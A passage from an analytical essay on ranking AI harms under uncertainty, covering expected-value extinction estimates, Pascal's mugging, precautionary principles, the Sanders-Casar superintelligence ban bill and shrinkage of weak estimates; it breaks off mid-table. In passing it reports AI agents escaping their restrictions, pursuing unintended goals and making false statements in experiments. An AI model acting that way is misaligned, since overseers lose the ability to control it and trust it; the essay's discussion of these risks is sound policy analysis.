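| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2% and varying most of the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and exactly zero in 33%. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford article (Gilson, 2026). In the same article, Jones says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

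The cases where the best level of spending is zero matter as much as the average. They arise when even the first dollar buys too little safety to be worth it. With the other baseline values unchanged, this happens once the initial risk is below about a quarter of 1%. The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly, so for someone who accepts that forecast and the rest of Jones's baseline, the best level of spending is zero. The model therefore doesn't settle the dispute between worried experts and sceptical forecasters, but it does show that the best level of spending differs by several per cent of GDP depending on who is right.

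The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Jones has no data on how much extinction risk a dollar of safety research removes, so the simulations try almost every value, and their average depends on treating all those values as equally likely. The $10 million figure is also uncertain here, because agencies apply it to small risks to a few people at a time, and it may not hold for a risk that would kill everyone at once. Jones draws a comparison with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This shows that countries will make sacrifices on this scale but, as Jones concedes, not that 4% was the right amount.

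A programme can also pass a cost-benefit test without ranking first. At Jones's baseline values, the first $900 million or so would cut the risk by one part in 100,000, which is what the programme against Harm C achieves. If each of the three invented programmes cost that much, the cost per expected life saved would be $450,000 for A, $360,000 for B and $1.1 million for C. If every life is worth $10 million, the benefits of all three far exceed their costs, but C still ranks last. Jones's results support spending much more on AI risk, but they don't imply taking the money from other life-saving programmes.

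Another economic model, in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), gives a similarly large estimate. It implies that even at a 1% risk of AI catastrophe, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, for ever, to eliminate that risk. Nobody knows how to eliminate it completely, so this figure is better read as an upper limit on spending than as a recommended amount.

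### Counting future generations

The estimate of Harm C so far counts only the 8 billion people alive now. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived later. Jones makes a modest allowance for them by counting as many future people as there are people today, which raises the optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Other calculations give much larger figures. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. With 100-year lifespans, that makes 10^16 future lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom considers these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and digital minds.

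On this calculation, the programme against C no longer ranks last. It lowers the probability of extinction by a 100,000th of 1%, or one in 10 million. With 10^16 lives at stake, it saves a billion lives in expectation, compared with 2,500 for the programme against B. Plausible doubts about the effectiveness of the programme against C could not close this gap.

Whether to count these lives is a moral question that more evidence about AI won't answer. Some people think that it is good to create happy people, and that an empty future would therefore be an immense loss. Others think that people who never exist have lost nothing. The second group can still regard extinction as terrible for the 8 billion people alive today.

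Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should leave the far future out of the main calculation. If its value were overwhelming, governments ought to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would rightly refuse. They think the interests of living people are enough to justify many precautions under an ordinary cost-benefit test, because they estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. Their argument needs no view about people who don't exist yet, but the estimate relies mainly on one philosopher's credences, with AI contributing more than half of the risk, so it has the same weak foundation as Harm C.

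Counting the far future also doesn't necessarily make extinction the only thing that matters. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that the long-term future has overriding importance, but argues that many other ways of improving it rival preventing existential catastrophe in expected value.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count and that expected value is the right rule, but he disputes the arithmetic. In his figure, Bostrom assumes that if humanity escapes one catastrophe, it will survive for the whole billion years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) points out that humanity would have to escape all the later catastrophes too. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep its risk of extinction below about two in a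 million per century. Many people who make these calculations think the risk this century is closer to one in six.

A simple model in a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, shows how much this matters. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r)/r, which is 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 999v if it is 0.1%.

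If somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival brings this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, which equals f × v. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century, whatever the initial risk. A higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to save, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

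*Three mistakes* also questions Bostrom's estimate of the number of future people. The estimate assumes the population will stay near a level the planet could support, but birth rates are below replacement in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. Thorstad cites a projection by two demographers in which at most about 30 billion more people will be born, even if nothing ever wipes humanity out.

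The value of the programme against Harm C changes drastically. The programme still lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10 million, but the value of that reduction depends on the future it protects.

| Lives counted | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's 10^16 future lives | 1 billion |
| 10 billion lives per century, with a constant 1% risk per century | 100,000 |
| 10 billion lives per century, with a constant 20% risk per century | 5,000 |
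| 30 billion future births and no later extinction | 3,000 |
| Only people alive now | 800 |

In the third and fourth rows, the figure for C is only slightly higher than the 2,500 lives that the programme against B would save. The guess about the programme's effectiveness matters again, and so do any long-term effects of preventing B.

Thorstad tests the point on a published estimate for biological risk. Under one of the estimate's three models, a $250 billion programme that cut this risk by 1% in every century would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes and counts only the programme's effect on this century's biological risk. These changes raise the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best work on global health.

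However, the risk may not stay constant. Perhaps humanity is in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period before it learns to handle its own technology. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would then add an expected 16 centuries of human survival, compared with 0.1 centuries if the risk stayed at 20% permanently. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut adds only 0.4 centuries, because humanity will probably not survive until the safe period.

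Thorstad doubts that a short time of perils is likely, because future technology could be more dangerous than today's and hopes that humanity will become wiser are vague. One economic argument is that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that this argument treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main worry is new technology, and that it assumes societies will spend optimally on a problem that every country would like to leave to others.

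These objections are persuasive against anyone who simply multiplies a small change in risk by 10^16, but they have two limits. First, *High risk, low reward* explicitly sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the other dangers. For many people who worry about AI, that possibility is the main reason to think this century is special. Second, nobody knows the long-run risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give survival for a billion years either a very high or a very low probability. Even a small credence in a safe future accounts for most of the expected value. Someone who gives the two-century time of perils a 10% chance, and a permanent 20% risk a 90% chance, should value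 the same cut at 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times its value if the risk never falls.

Thorstad concludes that preventing extinction may be valuable but is probably not astronomically valuable. This conclusion does not reduce the 80 million expected deaths in Harm C, because all of those people are alive today.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Multiplying probability by size also lets a large enough promise outweigh a very small chance that it will be kept. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the mugger will deliver. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more suspicious, the mugger could have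 offset the lower probability by promising more days.

Philosophers call the general claim *fanaticism*. Wilkinson defines it as the view that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite good, however large, some finite prize is so big that the tiny chance of it is better than having the good for certain. Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses research on existential risk to construct a version of Pascal's mugging in which a stranger in a pub argues that buying him a pint has a minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future.

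Most people want to reject fanaticism, but Beckstead and Thomas show that doing so has unwelcome consequences. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 99.9%. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

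There are only three ways to judge such a sequence. One can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism, or what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. One can say that the man should refuse one of the trades, even though it lowers his chances by only a thousandth, and however large the prize. They call this timidity. One can also say that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z.

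Timidity leads to odd conclusions about saving lives, even though it sounds like common sense. A timid theory may hold that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. The natural way to defend this judgement is to put a ceiling on how much value there can be. The importance of saving lives then depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling, and so on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies or, in Wilkinson's example, in ancient Egypt. A charity choosing between malaria nets and AI research would therefore need archaeological evidence about past lives.

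Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold is simpler, but the answer then depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold. But those years could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and if one lists them separately, the rule ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by discounting only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, but they find the resulting rule still implausibly timid.

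Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unpalatable, and point out that reckless theories have a further problem, because they let any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweigh every finite good. Nobody seems to have a satisfactory general theory of such cases. An official can manage without one most of the time, because an estimate of one in ten quadrillion is usually worthless. It could be wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction without anyone noticing. Shrinkage starts from the unreliability of such estimates.

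### Whether AI risk is a case of this kind

The paradoxes of tiny probabilities and vast stakes mostly don't arise for someone who puts the risk of extinction at several per cent. If a government believes the risk is 5% and has a plan that would cut it by a tenth, the plan has a one in 200 chance of preventing extinction. Counting only people alive now, that would save 40 million lives in expectation. Neither the probability nor the number of lives is anywhere near the range where the paradoxes begin. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* observes that people reason about chances of 1% and 10% all the time, and that it is ordinary foresight to prepare for something that will probably not happen.

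One good reply, from a comment on that essay, is that critics who compare AI safety to Pascal's wager often mean that the vast future is improbable, and a high risk of extinction this century makes it even less likely. This argument, which is close to Thorstad's, counts against relying on 10^16 future lives, but not against concern for the 8 billion people alive today.

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* raises a more awkward objection, that the chance of making a difference matters and the size of the risk does not. Suppose God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger is almost certainly lying. Similarly, a donor who knows that Harm C has a 1% probability still knows very little about the programme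 against it, which has only one chance in 10 million of preventing the disaster.

People act on chances as small as one in 10 million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of airline pilots, who rehearse for engine failure although it causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Each rehearsal reduces that risk only slightly. The essay suggests not worrying about Pascal's mugging when the probability is one in a million or higher. On its own, the programme against C falls just below that threshold. But 10,000 equally effective programmes would together cut the risk by a tenth and have a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the disaster. It would be odd to approve of the whole effort but reject each programme as too small.

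Small contributions add up only if they all push in the same direction. A comment in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* points out that people who work on AI safety often think some of their colleagues' respected projects raise the risk, and disagree about which ones. If a programme has one chance in 10 million of preventing a catastrophe and one in 12 million of causing one, its expected benefit is a sixth of what it first appeared to be, and slightly worse odds would make it harmful on balance. Decades of accident investigations show that a pilot's rehearsal helps. There is no comparable evidence yet for work on loss of control of AI, so a funder who knows that the problem is large may still not know whether a particular grant reduces it.

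## Ranking by precaution

Ranking by expected harm requires a probability for each harm and an estimate of how much each remedy would change it. Nobody has reliable figures of either kind for loss of control of AI. Precautionary rules are a way to decide what to do about a serious threat before such figures exist. They come mainly from environmental policy, where regulators had the same difficulty with new chemicals and climate change. The name "precautionary principle" covers rules of very different strength, so people who disagree about it may have different rules in mind.

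### Three versions of the principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. It rules out using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage, but it does not require any particular action.

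In the worked example, Harm A is an observed harm that kills 20,000 people over ten years, Harm B has a 5% chance of killing a million, and Harm C is a 1% chance of human extinction. There is little scientific uncertainty about A. Under the Rio version, an official cannot reject a programme against B or C merely because the evidence consists of test results or an argument. The programme still has to be cost-effective, but all three passed that test at about $900 million each. An official applying the Rio version would therefore approve all three and need another rule to rank them.

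A stronger version puts the burden of proof on the developer. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, calls for precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It adds that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Drug regulation already works like this, since a company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

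A company whose product contributes to Harm A could not meet this burden, because people are already dying, so it would have to fix the product or withdraw it. For Harm B, a company could run trials to show that its safeguards stop people who try to bypass them. For Harm C, no company can currently show that it would keep control of a much more capable system. This version therefore stops activities based on how hard it is to prove them safe, not how dangerous they are. Somebody also has to decide how much proof is enough. A developer might be able to show that the chance of extinction is below 1%, but probably not that it is below one in a million.

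The most extreme version is maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Probability does not affect the ranking, so C would rank above B and B above A even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion.

Maximin gives people who are worried about AI no reason to fund the programme against C, even though the rule sounds suited to them. The programme lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99999%, so extinction is still the worst possible outcome. Under maximin, a measure makes a difference only if it removes the worst outcome completely.

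| Policy | If people can control advanced AI | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Continue development | Large gains | Extinction |
| Continue, and fund the programme against C | Large gains | Extinction, very slightly less likely |
| A ban that works everywhere | No gains | No deaths |
| A ban that one country ignores | Gains, mostly for that country | Extinction |

Under maximin, the ban that works everywhere ranks first and the other three policies are equally bad. That ban loses its advantage if nuclear war could also cause extinction, because then every policy has the same worst outcome. Anyone who uses maximin therefore has to restrict it to outcomes the decision could change.

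### When avoiding the worst case is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), argued that maximin makes sense only in special circumstances. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in a theory of justice, and added the fourth:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount heavily the ones they have.
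2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

One condition for using maximin is that reliable probabilities are unavailable. Fraud fails this condition because complaint records give a rough idea of how common it is. Loss of control comes much closer to meeting it, since nobody can yet check the accuracy of forecasts of extinction from AI. But people who trust an estimate of several per cent do not need maximin, because expected harm already gives them a strong reason to act.

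Missing probabilities can be one reason for pessimism, but there are others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes *ambiguity aversion*, which means assuming unfavourable probabilities when no precise ones are available, from *risk avoidance*, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight. An ambiguity-averse official who thinks the chance of losing control is between 0.2% and 10% will act as if it were close to 10%. If better experiments narrow the range to between 0.2% and 0.5%, that official will become much less cautious. A risk-avoidant official will still take more precautions than expected harm alone would justify, even if the probability is known to be exactly 0.3%.

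*Little interest in further gains.* This is the hardest condition for AI to meet. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, opposes a ban, arguing that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families. Someone with an incurable disease might be less willing to give up those gains for safety than a healthy person in a rich country.

*Unacceptable alternatives.* Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome. But the worst outcome of the cautious option must be tolerable, and a ban's might not be. A government could abuse the surveillance needed to enforce the ban, or another country could secretly build the dangerous system anyway.

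The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make the condition that outcomes be realistic easier to meet than it was three years ago, but irreversible loss of control is still a theory-based harm.

Gardiner's conditions support a temporary pause better than a permanent ban, because a pause postpones most of the gains instead of giving them up. But it would only postpone the danger too, unless people used the time to learn how to control advanced AI.

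*There is no core to precaution* objects that no single rule captures what careful people do. It uses practices from navigation to argue that such practices don't fall on a scale from weak to strong. A captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and choose a route further from the rocks, and none of these is a stronger or weaker form of another. This is a good objection to treating maximin as the whole of precaution. But someone choosing between a pause and a ban still needs reasons, and Gardiner's conditions help to identify them.

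### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is self-defeating, because inaction and regulation carry risks too. For example, releasing an AI tool that finds software flaws might help criminals break into a hospital, while withholding it might leave open a flaw that the hospital's own staff would have found with it. A rule against every action that might cause serious harm forbids both. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks, usually the ones that come to mind most easily.

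In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein proposed a narrower form of precaution that applies only to catastrophic harm. In its modest version, regulators take account of the expected value of even very unlikely catastrophes. A stronger version lets them pay more than the expected loss, as people do when they insure a house. If they cannot assign probabilities, they may sometimes use maximin. In each case, they must also consider the precaution's cost and any new risks it creates.

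Suppose a government adopts the insurance form and counts every expected death in a catastrophe as three. The programme against C then scores 2,400 instead of 800 and moves ahead of the programme against A, which scores 2,000. It stays behind the programme against B, whose score rises from 2,500 to 7,500 because a million deaths are also a catastrophe. Giving catastrophes extra weight can therefore move a feared disaster above an observed harm, but it does not help the government choose between disasters.

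Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) gives the most useful reply to the charge of self-defeat. Steel argued that precautions must be proportionate, which requires *consistency* and *efficiency*. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a measure must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the measures that meet this requirement.

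A precautionary rule might require governments to prevent any catastrophe that has a credible mechanism. However, one country's ban on advanced AI might allow a less careful country to build it first. If that route to catastrophe is also credible, the rule forbids the ban it was supposed to justify. The rule still permits measures with no comparable side effect, such as requiring companies to check that their test computers are cut off from the internet. But to decide on a ban, officials have to judge whether the danger from the ban is about as credible as the danger from AI. That is close to comparing probabilities, which the precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

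### How low the bar should be

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price starts from the rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that people set the burden of proof according to how bad a mistake would be. For example, emergency rooms treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

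Price's rule needs neither maximin nor any special attitude to risk. Suppose a measure costs c and would remove a fraction e of the probability p of a harm of size L. It is worth its cost if:

p > c / (e × L)

The bar on the right falls as the harm gets larger and rises as the measure gets more expensive. With lives valued at $10 million each, a $10 million research project that would remove one part in 10,000 of the risk is worth funding against a harm that would kill a million people if the harm's probability is above 1%. Against extinction, the bar is about one in 800,000. A $1 trillion pause that removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile against extinction if the probability is above one in 8,000, but against the smaller harm it would only break even, even if that harm were certain. A probability high enough to justify research into a danger may therefore be too low to justify a more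 expensive measure against it. The fractions of risk removed are guesses, as they were for the programmes in the worked example.

Price suggests how safe AI ought to be by comparing it with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. At that rate, Harm C would still mean 800 expected deaths. The comparison leaves open what corresponds to a flight, which could be the release of one model, a year of development or the whole technology.

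Price criticises people who dismiss the risk. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, described warnings about extinction as fearmongering and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. Price replies that the bar for dismissing such a danger is exceedingly high, and that *Nature* had assembled no body of expertise comparable to that of the worried scientists. He considers the dismissal "little short of reckless", though he stresses that *Nature* was not uniquely at fault.

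This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the danger as nonsense. It has less force against an editor who accepts that the danger deserves investigation but thinks the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere. Price also says little about the consequences of a false alarm, which are small if it leads to a research project but could be very large if it leads to a ban.

A standard of evidence that drops as the potential harm grows also needs a filter, or any imagined catastrophe will qualify if someone makes it large enough. The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that if the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a measure, governments must cut carbon emissions because warming might be catastrophic, and must also not cut them because the economic upheaval might end in nuclear war. Price would rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm as the filter, and he adds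 that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Hopster observes that scholars who disagree about almost everything else to do with precaution seem to agree that it is warranted only against a realistic possibility. It is hard to say what counts as realistic. Carter and Peterson criticise a European Union formulation as unhelpfully vague, and its phrase "possible danger" rules out very little.

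For AI, a workable filter might require a mechanism consistent with established science and evidence for at least some of its steps. Loss of control passes because researchers have seen agents pursue unintended goals and get round restrictions. A chatbot ending the world by discovering a magic word fails because no established science supports such a mechanism. Requiring a documented instance of the harm would be too strict, because it would exclude every theory-based harm. Any threshold treats two nearly identical harms differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. This matters less if passing the filter leads only to an investigation, and more burdensome measures require stronger evidence.

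### Resilience as an alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They recommend *resilience*, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and keep working, over precautions that restrict who may build powerful models. They argue that such restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures then affect everyone, and keep useful tools from the people who defend computer systems.

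Some of their proposals would help on almost any view of AI. These include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, better early warning and stronger defences for software and public health. They also favour competition and openly available models, though they concede that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

The case is strong for Harms A and B. A bank that delays suspicious transfers protects customers whether or not the scammer used AI, and a hospital with working backups can survive an attack that nobody predicted. The case is harder to make for Harm C, because nobody recovers from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a catastrophe would develop through smaller failures that people could stop. That is plausible, but only if people notice those failures in time. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped their restrictions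 in July 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Developers also cannot recall an openly available model once people have copied it, so open release would be hard to reverse if the optimistic view proved wrong.

Preparing to respond can make sense even if AI develops quickly. According to the summary by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND treats a transition to superintelligence as a serious possibility and still recommends keeping options open. RAND wants the United States to invest in AI safety, develop ways to verify international agreements, and write emergency plans. Much of this is also precaution in the Rio sense, since it means spending money now on a danger of unknown size. Preparation and precaution conflict over measures such as releasing open models, which might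 make society more resilient to one harm and more exposed to another.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a strongly precautionary bill in the US Congress on September 23, 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as any system that either outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Developers would also have to stop work on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules.

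Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, after the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment. These requirements put the burden of proof on the developer. The permanent ban is closer to maximin, because it doesn't depend on any estimate of probability and gives developers no chance to prove that a superintelligent system is safe. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

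The sponsors base their case on recent incidents and on the companies' own promises. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards. It also argues that because AI has been used to create new viruses, it could help develop weapons that kill tens of millions. That inference leaves out most of the steps between designing a virus and carrying out an attack, though a precautionary argument does not need proof of every step.

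Some supporters could justify drastic action from expected harm alone, without a precautionary principle, because they believe catastrophe is likely. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, calls existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

The weakest part of the bill is its test for which systems to ban. It bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors described current models as able to automate such research. Another is the capacity to deceive people,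 and existing models have made false statements in experiments. Read literally, the ban could cover most of the leading AI systems, although Casar says the bill would not pause all of them. A measured threshold for each trait would fit the sponsors' stated aim better than "could lead to".

The bill also has a problem with consistency, because a ban in one country might help a less careful developer elsewhere. It partly addresses this by requiring the government to seek international agreements, but the pause would start without waiting for them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the permanent ban but accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. Gardiner's conditions lead to the same position. Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, and in November Casar proposed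 a narrower one against AI that designs and builds better AI.

### Present harms with disputed causes

Precaution can also favour action on harms that are already happening, since an injury may be well documented while its cause is still disputed. Several families have sued chatbot companies after their teenage children confided in a chatbot and later died by suicide. It is very hard to establish what would have happened without the chatbot, and a regulator who waited for proof of causation might wait for years. Under the Rio version, doubt about causation is no reason to postpone cheap measures, such as directing a suicidal user to a crisis line.

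Moving the burden of proof can help even more where the victims cannot collect evidence. A rejected job applicant has no access to the screening program that made the decision, but the company selling it can test it for bias. A rule could require the company to do so before anyone has estimated how many people such programs treat unfairly.

Large precautions against present harms need as much scrutiny as large precautions against extinction. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes protective laws. According to congress.wiki, those laws would have to cover workers, utility costs, the environment and community approval as well as AI safety. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, but their contribution to a household's higher bill is often hard to separate from that of fuel prices or old power lines. Making the centres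 pay for their own grid connections might deal with that harm at a much lower cost than a moratorium, and Steel's efficiency requirement would then favour it.

A single bill can also treat the two kinds of harm differently. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, one bill would require chatbot and companion services to protect children. For loss of control, it would instead set up a government programme to evaluate advanced AI and collect data on how likely such incidents are.

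## Giving less weight to estimates with weak support

Shrinkage moves a weakly supported estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. This usually lowers the ranking of a serious threat with weak evidence, whereas a precautionary rule lets officials act on such a threat despite the weak evidence. People shrink estimates informally when they compare restaurants. Three reviews averaging 5 stars are less impressive than 200 averaging 4.75, because three customers might just have been lucky or generous.

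Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the restaurant example in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). He was arguing with donors who multiplied several guesses together and gave to whichever charity scored highest. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. The donors' method favours the research because it ignores how reliable each figure is.

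BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, did better by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews would score 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

The general formula is:

posterior mean = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), with w = σ0² / (σ0² + s²)

The *prior mean* is the value one would expect for a case of this kind before looking at it, and the *posterior mean* is the corrected estimate. The prior spread, σ0, is how much the true values of such cases vary, and s is the typical error of the estimate. If s equals σ0, the estimate's weight w is a half, and the posterior mean falls midway between the estimate and the prior mean. If s is ten times σ0, the weight is about 1%, so the estimate has little effect. The formula assumes that both the true values and the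 errors are normally distributed (bell-shaped).

Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and someone promises a benefit of X with an error as large as X, the posterior mean is X/(X² + 1). That is about 0.1 for a promise of 10 and 0.001 for a promise of 1,000, so the bigger promise gives a smaller estimate. Treating the promise as 99.99% likely to be false does not have this effect, so Karnofsky thought that the argument-failure formula of Ord and colleagues could make an extravagant claim look cautious. Toby Ord replied in the comments that he too adjusts estimates towards a prior, but that a normal curve, or one on a logarithmic scale, is the wrong shape for extreme cases.

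### The optimiser's curse

When several estimates are each right on average, the largest of them is still too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. In their example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect its value to fall short of the estimate by that much. With 30 options the expected shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

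The optimizer's curse is smaller when the options really differ, but not as small as Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in their simulation. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed. The chooser still picks the best option 73% of the time. As *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses, the curse makes people too optimistic about their choice, which is different from making the choice wrong. Similarly, a builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

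Choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 15 well-studied charity programmes and 15 speculative ones. The two groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative programme 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A donor who ignored the speculative programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate. Shrinkage, which gave the well-studied estimates a weight of 0.8 and the speculative ones a weight of 0.2, did better than either approach.

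A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises this worry about comparing AI safety research with giving cash to poor people, where the short-term benefits are much better understood. The worry also applies to rankings of harms. In the Delphi study, dangerous capabilities had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe among 24 risks, at 21.5%. That figure is probably a little too high because it came top. Shrinking all 24 figures towards their average would reduce this problem, but would not help if the experts as a group were too worried or too relaxed.

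### Harms A, B and C after shrinkage

In the invented example, the unadjusted expected deaths over ten years were 20,000 for Harm A, 50,000 for B and 80 million for C. Numbers this far apart are easier to handle on a log10 scale, where an increase of 1 means ten times as many deaths. On that scale, A is 4.3, B is 4.7 and C is 7.9.

Suppose the prior mean is 3 and the prior spread is 1, so that a typical harm causes about 1,000 expected deaths and roughly two-thirds of harms cause between 100 and 10,000. Suppose also that the errors are 0.15 for A, 0.7 for B and 2 for C. The estimates could then easily be too high or too low by a factor of 1.4 for A, 5 for B and 100 for C. The weight for C is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and its corrected value is 3 + 0.2 × (7.9 − 3) = 3.98, or about 9,600 deaths.

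| Harm | Unadjusted estimate | Weight | Median after shrinkage | Mean after shrinkage |
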